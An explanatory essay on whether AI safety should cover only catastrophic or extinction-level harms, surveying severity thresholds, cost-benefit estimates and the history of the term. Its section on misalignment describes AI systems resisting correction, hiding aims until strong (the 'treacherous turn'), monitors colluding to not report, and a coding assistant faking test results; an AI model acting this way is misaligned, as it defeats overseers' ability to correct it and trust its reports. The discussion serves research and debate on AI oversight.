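# Limiting AI safety work to catastrophic and extinction-level harms

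## What a severity threshold is

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The researchers, funders, companies and lawmakers who use the term disagree about which harms it covers. Some apply a severity threshold, a stated level of harm below which a risk, a research project or an incident does not count. Others count every harm AI causes, and still others define the field by how harm comes about.

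Suppose an AI safety fund has money for one of two projects. One is an audit of a hiring tool that seems to mark down applicants with foreign names. The other is a test of whether a new language model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If the fund supports any work that prevents harm from AI, both projects are eligible, and its staff must compare how many people each harm would reach, how severe and how likely it would be, and how much difference each project would make. If the fund supports only work against mass death, the audit is ineligible, however cheap and well designed it is, because biased hiring doesn't cause mass death. A severity threshold determines eligibility rather than priority, so a funder without one could still choose the pathogen test every time.

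The audit would usually be classed as AI ethics, which is research on fairness, privacy, accountability, labour, power and other moral questions about AI, mostly concerning systems already in use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) defined AI ethics and AI safety so that they could sort 69,290 conference papers. They defined AI ethics as research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk and similar threats. The phrase "catastrophic risk" makes severity an explicit part of their definition of AI safety.

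Other definitions set no minimum severity. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", under which even a small harm can be unacceptable because of how likely it is or whom it affects. Habli clearly includes physical and psychological injury, but is unsure whether discrimination belongs to safety or to the wider field of responsible AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) restricts neither the severity nor the kind of harm. It counts a project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so the hiring audit clearly qualifies.

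### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

The vocabulary for the top of the scale is older than today's AI systems. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the standard definition of an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by grading risks on scope (how many people suffer) and intensity (how badly each of them suffers). On this scale, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal.

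Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives a shorter definition, a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reproduces. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, as *What is existential security?* explains. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with eight billion people living under it would be an existential catastrophe by both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but not an extinction.

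Writers do not always distinguish existential risk from extinction risk. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who limited existential risk to extinction, but they cite two other works whose authors believe this narrow usage is the most common. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the broad definition unclear too, because the loss could mean lost potential or lost expected value, and the second reading raises the question of whose probabilities to use.

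Global catastrophic risks include existential risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) defines a global catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale, whether or not humanity can recover from it. The two world wars, the Black Death and the Spanish flu all qualify, although humanity survived them.

### Five choices inside a threshold

A threshold looks like a single number. Whoever sets one has in fact made several decisions, some of them perhaps without noticing.

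A severity threshold also depends on what it counts. Engineers who build weapons and vehicles for the US Department of Defense grade hazards under a system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). Its top severity category includes death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, and any loss of $10 million or more. Bostrom and Ćirković give their examples in deaths and money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts people "affected", which is much looser, because a world recession could affect a tenth of humanity and kill few of them. Another option is to measure whether the harm is permanent. By Bostrom's test, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that it would be extremely horrible. All of these measures capture the hiring tool's harm poorly, because its victims lose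 wages and fair treatment, and only the wages could be included in a total, if somebody added them up.

Bostrom and Ćirković set the amount of harm only loosely. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would fall short of a global catastrophe, and a pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would be one. They call their definition "vague" for anything in between, a range that spans a factor of a thousand, and they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, nevertheless gave the upper figures as the definition. Pairing deaths with dollars also implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone intended it. The rate is $1 million per death in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition and $10 million in the military standard.

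Anyone setting a threshold must also decide whether the harm has to come from one event. Faulty dosing software that killed one patient a week in each of 200 hospitals would take about 10,400 lives a year, though no recorded event would involve more than one death. This would count as a disaster under a rule that totals the year's deaths, but under a rule that assesses each event separately, nothing would rank above an ordinary medical error. Some AI laws, such as California's SB 53, contain a single-incident clause, which requires all the deaths or damage to arise from one event. Outside law, the question is usually left to intuition. Bostrom and Ćirković concede that their list of past catastrophes could grow by "innumerable" entries, depending on how one divides up misfortunes and chronic conditions. The list includes the famines in British India as one item, and whether they meet a threshold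 can depend on whether they are counted as one catastrophe or a dozen.

The element most often missing from severity thresholds is likelihood. Bostrom treats probability, meaning the best estimate available at the time, as a third dimension of any risk. The builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. If any chance above zero is enough, though, a severity threshold can produce odd rankings. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people and another is certain to kill 5,000. A threshold of 10 million deaths includes the first and excludes the second, even though the expected loss (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) is 1,000 deaths for the first and 5,000 for the second. Defenders of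 such thresholds mostly reply with reasons why a very large loss is worse than its death toll alone would make it. A few writers do include likelihood. Nate Soares's bar in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022) combines a billion deaths with a probability of 50%.

The remaining choice is how directly AI must cause the harm. A driverless car steers itself into a wall, while a diagnostic program advises a doctor, who then decides. Habli counts both as harm caused by AI, and would trace the causes back to the people who collected the training data. Vold and Harris draw a similar line for extinction. A direct risk kills everyone at once, whereas a nuclear war would more probably cause extinction over years, through ruined land and hunger. They require only that AI be a necessary part of the cause, and they judge direct extinction by AI to be even less probable than the indirect kind.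 A rule requiring direct causation would therefore exclude much of what worries people about catastrophe. It would exclude the pathogen test, because a person has to make the pathogen and release it. In the hiring case a manager may likewise make the final decision, so the two proposals look much alike on causation and only the severity rule separates them.

### How far "catastrophic" stretches

Since authors make these choices differently, the same word covers harms that differ by a factor of billions.

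| What earns the word | Where |
|---|---|
| One death, or a $10 million loss | MIL-STD-882E |
| Thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage | A definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses |
| Ten million deaths, or $10 trillion | Bostrom and Cirkovic, for a global catastrophe |
| About a tenth of the world's people affected, with recovery possible | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Everyone dead | Extinction, the extreme case of existential risk |

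The threshold of thousands of deaths comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that definitions set at this level omit other harms that misaligned systems could cause, such as the psychological damage a flattering chatbot might do. The threshold of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, is listed above the threshold of ten million deaths. But it counts people affected, not deaths, so some events would meet it without killing ten million people.

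The military standard uses "catastrophic" differently from the other entries in the table. There it is the highest of four severity categories, and engineers combine the category with an estimate of probability to grade the risk. A hazard that could only injure somebody gets a lower category but is still recorded. In much writing about AI, harms that are less than catastrophic are outside the subject. Two people can therefore agree that AI safety should give special weight to catastrophic harm when one means a fatal crash and would still record lesser harms, and the other means the end of civilisation and would ignore them.

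### How the label "AI safety" changed

Vold and Harris follow the worry about machines taking over back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing in 1951. Bostrom's 2002 paper had an entry for "badly programmed superintelligence", with the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculator. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and kill everyone. People with that worry didn't need a severity threshold, because the only harm they were considering was already of the most severe kind.

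The label then widened, partly by design. David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, describes the change as an insider in *Alignment and Safety, part one*. In Krueger's view, people concerned with extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, in which a system such as a cleaning robot finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. None of these problems depends on how many people get hurt.

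The broadening of "AI safety" succeeded, and some in the same community came to regret it. They began to say "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution. Krueger recalls that a fellow research director at the institute accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but declined the existential one. The meaning of "alignment" also broadened. Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the word was invented to name the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is how to build a system that one could trust with power. By 2024, a training course on alignment gave image generators that exacerbate stereotypes as an example of misalignment (Jones, *What is AI alignment?*, 2024).

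*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives a rival history that starts from safety engineering, whose practitioners had long worked to keep the risk of harm to health, property and the environment at an acceptable level. In this history, existential risk, systemic injustice and users' emotional wellbeing are all later additions. The two accounts are compatible if Krueger is describing who popularised a name and Fearnley and Habli are describing an older practice. Fearnley and Habli's result depends on where they start, and they acknowledge that safety scientists have other definitions. Still, it makes it hard for either side of the present dispute to claim that safety originally meant what they mean by it.

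The dispute became public in 2023, when governments took up the term. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition and included discriminatory hiring algorithms in its own list of safety harms. The summit's discussion paper listed societal harms such as bias alongside misuse and loss of control. In *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Fearnley and Habli cite these statements as evidence that the term's meaning was widening. Silva and Oduro recount that in the same year Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, when asked about biometric surveillance, said such issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct.

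The meaning of "safety" now mattered more. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Policymakers were also using the term with different meanings. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compared the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill on critical harms, and concluded that a model could be safe under the bill and still fall short of the Blueprint. The term's breadth also caused political problems. Krueger thinks that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used its association with work on racial and gender bias to dismiss fears about unemployment and extinction too, and that this led some organisations to speak of "AI security" instead. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which listed systemic discrimination among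 its safety concerns in 2024, is now called the AI Security Institute.

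## The case for working only on catastrophic harm

Some people who reserve the name AI safety for work against catastrophe think that ordinary harms matter less, while others think only that those harms belong to another field. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds a mild form of the first view. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him as calling the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he adds that bias and discrimination need urgent attention too.

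Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, describes ethics and safety as a division of labour. His impression is that safety researchers almost never complain about the work ethicists actually do. This fits Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) limits the plan to severe harm "even though other risks are also important".

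The five arguments below support two different conclusions. The arguments from scale and neglect support ranking hiring bias below extinction. Anyone who does this has to compare the two, and a cheap audit that spares many people could reverse the ranking for a particular grant. The arguments about second chances, methods and labels support leaving hiring bias to another field. That requires showing that the two kinds of work differ enough to need separate people, methods or names, but it doesn't require a ranking, so a person could accept all three arguments while thinking discrimination as serious as extinction.

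### Scale

Suppose one programme would avert 10,000 deaths over ten years, perhaps by catching errors in hospital software. Another programme, at the same cost, would lower the chance of an event that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, from 1% to 0.99%. That is a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which multiplied by 800 million gives 80,000 expected deaths averted, eight times as many as the hospital programme.

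| Cut in the chance of the event | Expected deaths averted | Compared with the hospital programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | 80 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 times as many |
| 1 in 80,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | About a twelfth as many |

The break-even cut is 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125 of a percentage point. This looks easy to achieve if the initial risk was larger than that. If the event had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, eliminating the risk would avert 8,000 expected deaths, and the hospital programme would save more lives.

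The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, worked out a fuller version of this sum that puts no value on future generations. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's model then sets the best ratio of prevention spending to consumption equal to three numbers multiplied together. They are the elasticity of the risk (the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%), the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With s as the share of income that goes on prevention, Jones's rough lower figures give:

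s / (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even a very weak return on spending would justify putting nearly 2% of GDP into prevention. Jones also ran the full model 10 million times with different values, letting the extinction risk vary between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, making spending a fifth as effective as in the central case is enough to bring the best level down to zero.

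Critics of the scale argument focus on this effectiveness figure because nobody has measured it. Jones offers the elasticity of 0.01 only as a plausible guess. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also rely on an assumed figure. They apply the US government's standard cost-benefit rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut the chance of an event killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. Even the discounted benefit exceeds the cost, but it would not if the package cut the risk by less than about 0.06 of a percentage point.

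Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. To make the lower figure plausible, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only where we are uncertain, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This helps readers picture the claim but is not evidence for it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than their chapter has room for. We can also learn little about AI in particular from the package, since they allot at most $10 billion of it to AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest to preventing pandemics.

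A hospital can count deaths before and after it changes its software, but nobody can make that comparison for an event that has never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual estimates "pseudo-quantification", speculation that looks like measurement because it is expressed as a number. The spread of the estimates supports their criticism. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. That difference of five percentage points is 4,000 times the break-even reduction in risk shown in the table.

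One reply is that the spending is justified even if the low estimates of the risk are right. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the low estimates of the AI scientist Yann LeCun and find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would still give up at least 10% of consumption each year to eliminate the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the money would eliminate the risk entirely, so it shows how much safety would be worth without estimating how much a research grant would reduce the risk.

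A better reply is that we can often tell that a safeguard helps without knowing the total risk, as with a second lock on a door. That is true, but to compare projects we also need to know how much each one helps. Suppose a project would remove one-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 1%, the project lowers it by 1 in 100,000 and the hospital programme is better, but if it is 2%, the reduction is 1 in 50,000 and the catastrophe project is better. No existing estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk. The scale argument is therefore a good reason to search hard for ways to reduce a large risk, but a much weaker reason to fund any particular project whose effect is a guess.

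Even when the calculation clearly favours catastrophe work, it supports only giving that work priority, which a field open to all harms could also do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophe work often wouldn't earn that priority. A defender of the threshold could answer that open competition favours whatever is easiest to measure. If a fund's staff ask every applicant for proof of deaths averted, the hospital programme can supply it and the catastrophe project never can, so a fund that wants any catastrophe work may have to set the money aside in advance. This is a practical reason to restrict a fund, but it is harder to turn it into a reason to restrict the whole field.

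### No second try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing problems as they appear, an approach Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a product in stages, collects incident reports, pays outsiders to find bugs, and tightens its safeguards where needed. Shah and colleagues recommend this for most risks of a new technology, because rules that come too early can cost a lot and prevent little harm. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

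With the worst harms, though, developers would first observe the problem when the disaster happened. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and say that developers must prepare for it before they have clear evidence that it is coming. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills, hoping to speed up medicine. If somebody then uses the system to develop a bioweapon, it is too late for the team to take back the release.

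Shah and colleagues set no death toll for severe harm and leave the exact threshold to society. They count extinction as severe but not a fatal crash by a self-driving car, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. More generally, no harm that happens regularly can be severe in their sense. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, and if AI drivers killed the same number in the same scattered way, the plan would cover none of those deaths. Its threshold depends on whether people get the chance to learn from a failure, rather than on how many people the failures kill.

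Shah and colleagues accept that acting before the evidence arrives may mean doing the wrong thing, and call this an "evidence dilemma". Researchers who work on future problems may produce safeguards that later prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary, and precautions that rest on thin evidence are more likely to do harm. So the argument shows that waiting is dangerous, but not that any particular precaution would help.

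DeepMind's plan also relies on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They use it to justify testing their methods on each generation of systems and preparing only for the next few steps. If the assumption holds, developers will get many chances to find flaws in their methods before a system can cause a catastrophe. Some of what they learn will come from small failures, which a strict severity threshold would exclude from safety work.

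The assumption is weaker than it may look, however, because it concerns capabilities, and harm need not grow in step with them. An AI system could get gradually better at designing pathogens for years without hurting anybody, until it was good enough for one user to succeed. The assumption also doesn't limit how fast capabilities improve. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. A gradual series of steps might then take so little calendar time that developers couldn't act on the warnings they got.

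Taken literally, the argument that there is no second try also applies only to extinction or a collapse that nobody could reverse. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people, and governments were still there afterwards to study what had gone wrong. The same would be true of an AI disaster that killed 10 million. For thresholds at that level, the argument has to be that the first disaster would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, which again depends on comparing the sizes of harms.

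### Neglect

A third argument is that companies, courts and regulators already have reasons to deal with lesser harms, so an extra safety researcher may add little. For example, a carmaker faces lawsuits and a recall if its cars brake for shadows, and a company loses customers if its chatbot insults them. These incentives are much weaker for catastrophes, because the company responsible could never pay for the damage.

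Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing 10 million deaths. At $10 million a life, the damage would be $100 trillion, so the expected loss to everyone else is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If its managers consider only the company's losses, they will refuse to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, although removing it would be worth fifty times that to the public.

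Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Jones writes that the actions of AI companies involve "huge" ones. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies to put profits ahead of safety, and they propose making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Liability would help with smaller disasters, but by itself it cannot make anyone pay more than they own. Shulman and Thornley add that if several developers could release a dangerous system and each estimates the danger separately, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead.

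*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that it is not enough to rely on safety to "take care of itself". The hope is that companies will make AI systems safe because following human intentions is a capability like any other, and customers will demand more of it as they give the systems more important jobs. This hope is most convincing for failures that customers notice, which the neglect argument already leaves to the market.

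But many present harms go unfixed for similar reasons. The hiring tool from the previous section is sold to employers but harms applicants. A rejected applicant with a foreign name never learns what score the tool gave them. Even if they suspect something, they have lost only a chance of a job, which is seldom worth a lawyer's fee. The vendor may therefore sell a biased tool for years without losing customers. Similarly, the carbon emissions from training AI models do a little harm to everybody, and no particular person can make the developer pay for it.

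Unlike the rejected applicants, artists whose work developers used as training data without permission could detect the harm, trace it to somebody and go to court, and some of them sued. This difference has little to do with how severe the harm was. A fund that looked for neglected problems would therefore find some catastrophic risks, but also many ordinary harms that would fall below any threshold for catastrophic harm.

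Some catastrophic risks get a lot of official attention. Shulman and Thornley report that the Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for work against biological catastrophes, while the National Science Foundation offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research. The neglect argument was strong for AI then, but neglect changes as people respond to it. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at leading conferences by 2025. Their definition of safety covers more than catastrophe, so the count doesn't prove that catastrophe research has enough people, but it does mean that people can't keep treating the field's neglect in 2020 as permanent.

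Defenders can still argue that catastrophic risks are more neglected than smaller harms. Victims of a biased tool can complain, a journalist can test the tool, and a court can order compensation afterwards. None of that can happen before a first catastrophe, and after an extinction no one would be alive to seek compensation. Neglect is therefore a good reason to give work on catastrophes extra weight, but it doesn't provide a natural cutoff for excluding all smaller harms.

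### A different kind of problem

Someone auditing a hiring tool, like someone inspecting a bridge, can assume that the thing being tested isn't trying to pass. The auditor sends the tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, compares the scores, and takes the result as a fair sample of how the tool behaves at other times. If an AI system were working against the people in charge of it, good behaviour under test would prove much less.

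Häggström sets out the argument that a capable AI system with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. Such a system would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to succeed, a possibility Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". Häggström accepts that nobody has proved this argument mathematically, but thinks it has stood up to more than a decade of criticism.

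Shah and colleagues organise their plan by who, if anyone, has bad intent, and they set aside mistakes, where nobody does. For misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, they borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider. Developers limit what it can reach, log what it does and have other AI systems monitor it. Testers check these defences by training or instructing the model to attempt something harmful and seeing how far it gets. Developers must also allow for collusion, because a misaligned monitor might deliberately fail to report what it sees.

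Another part of the plan deals with work that people can't judge for themselves. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They propose having two copies of a model point out the flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, in the hope that one will expose an error the judge would have missed. Ordinary quality control rarely needs such methods, because a factory inspector generally knows what a good part looks like.

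All this makes a reasonable case for a specialism, but one defined by how harm comes about rather than by how much there is. A coding assistant that knowingly fakes a test result to make its work look finished is acting against its developer's intentions, though it may waste only an afternoon of somebody's time. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' example of an innocent mistake is an AI system that overloads a power line and causes a blackout, which could kill people in hospitals and cold houses. A severity threshold would exclude the coding assistant, even though the special methods are meant for cases like it.

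The methods also overlap in practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce hate speech for the same reason that they produce instructions for bombs, which is what was in their training data. Research on how models work inside, or on how they respond to hostile inputs, is useful against both. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who puts the risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe at 10–20%, describes present systems as already misaligned in the sense that they often do things their designers didn't want, and suggests using them to practise techniques such as training for honesty. In a reply to that post, Stephen Casper rejects the general idea that existential safety work is separate from near-term work. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further and expresses doubt that a technique which shows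 no sign of working on today's models will work on later ones.

Those who want a separate field can answer that the overlap may not last, because methods that work while people can check a model's answers may fail once they can't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two of the best-known opponents of a catastrophe-only definition, say that applying today's results to future systems takes an extra assumption, whose plausibility varies from case to case. They also concede that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. But a specialism inside a broad field, like infectious disease within medicine, would be enough to meet that concern.

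### A clear label

The last argument is that the name "AI safety" now covers too much. In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and concerns about extinction got drawn into the controversy. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported complaints that the term had grown to cover everything from human extinction to whether image generators produced diverse enough pictures. Yudkowsky wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because, he argued, different problems need different thinking.

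Part of the worry is about politics. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that the wide definition grouped content moderation, which divides the parties, with preventing bioweapons, which doesn't. If conservatives came to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI", they might reject both kinds of work. More than a year earlier, Christiano had feared something similar would happen to the word "alignment". Companies were using alignment techniques to make their chatbots "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and people who found the chatbots annoying might turn against the idea of controlling what AI systems do. A commenter on the post thought this was already happening, and said that angry users had begun to train their own models after Stability AI retrained its image generator on data without sexual content. The backlash that Krueger describes in *Alignment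 and Safety, part one* suggests that the worry was reasonable.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that anyone diluted the term. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had defined the problem broadly from the start, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute was narrowing it to technical questions about future systems. Nelson also questioned whether the wider concerns were so divisive, since concerns about teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers all have some support in both parties. The political argument, however, depends on which associations reduce support for the work, not on who used the term first, and those associations may vary by country and government.

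Albergotti compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody asks the agency to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well, and it would probably do its job worse if they did. This is a fair point about how much one organisation can take on. But the agency's remit is limited by the kind of harm, not its severity, so it covers a fall from a ladder as well as an explosion. If AI safety followed the same model, it would leave out biased loans but include a single death caused by faulty dosing software, which a catastrophe threshold would exclude.

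Another question is which side should give up the word "safety". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, told Albergotti that people should be more precise, and talk about deepfakes if they mean deepfakes. Applied consistently, that advice would give work on survival a specific name and leave "safety" as the general term. Existing names include "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Yudkowsky has promoted and which is clear but has not caught on. If "safety" keeps the narrow meaning, a person who hears that a company's model is "safe" may wrongly suppose that somebody has checked how it treats loan applicants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that developers could exploit this confusion by talking about safety while they resist effective regulation.

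A separate name would remove that confusion, but it would also give up the respectability that, according to Krueger, the broad name was meant to bring. If the name referred only to survival, legislators and funders would know exactly what the work is for, and some who would have supported "safety" would not support "extinction prevention."

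## Extinction, mass death or slow decline

People who want a severity threshold for AI safety work disagree about which harms should meet it. Some count only human extinction. Others also count events that kill millions of people, and still others worry about a decline so gradual that it might never include such an event. "Extinction prevention" would therefore be the wrong name for much of the work on catastrophic harms.

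The choice affects which projects get funded. An underground refuge where a few thousand people could restart civilisation would do almost nothing about a disaster that killed ten million. A vaccine stockpile would do nothing for people slowly losing any say in how their country was run.

### Extinction only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They therefore set a very low bar for success. Yudkowsky has written that anyone who builds a powerful AGI and leaves some people alive has solved the alignment problem. Soares's standard for a "safe" AGI allows up to a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths, a risk that would be unacceptable for a car or a drug.

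Soares's reason is technical. Soares argues that reducing the chance of disaster from near certainty to a half would take most of the effort, and that a team that managed it could probably reduce the chance much further. Soares compares this to a randomised computation that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Repeating the computation many times and taking the majority answer almost eliminates the errors. The comparison is loose, because developers can't launch an AGI repeatedly and take the majority result. The AGI must also be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a deadly one. Otherwise a developer could pass the test with a system too weak to do anything.

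A threshold of a billion deaths isn't strictly an extinction threshold, because about seven billion people would still be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to care about the difference because they expect hardly any outcomes in between, but somebody who does expect such outcomes should care a great deal. By Soares's definition, an AGI that was certain to kill 300 million people could count as safe.

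The best-known philosophical argument for treating extinction separately from other catastrophes comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite, and they would be right if the difference were measured only in deaths. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors too would add 80 million.

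Bostrom turned this thought into maxipok, the rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule covers more than extinction, since a permanent world dictatorship isn't OK either, but the calculations used to support it usually concern extinction. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth a hundred million lives, ten times as much as preventing a disaster that was certain to kill ten million people.

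### The size of the future

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count like present ones, but disputes the calculations. If humanity's risk of extinction is r in every century, its chance of lasting N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to get r below about two in a million. Many longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions today, put the risk for this century at 15–20%. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction in risk therefore requires making the world about a hundred thousand times safer and keeping it that safe for ten million centuries.

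A grant made now can probably lower the risk only in this century or the next few. People who survive one danger also go on to face all the others, which Thorstad calls background risk. If a project lowers this century's risk by f and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the expected gain in lives is:

f × v / r

Here v is the number of lives in a century. With Bostrom's values for f (10⁻⁸) and v (a billion) and a risk of 20% per century, the gain is 50 lives rather than a hundred million. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the gain is 10,000 lives.

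Thorstad also reworks a published estimate of what $250 billion spent on biosecurity would achieve. In one of the original models, an extra year of life cost $18 to $50. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, and the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programmes provide an extra year of life for about $100.

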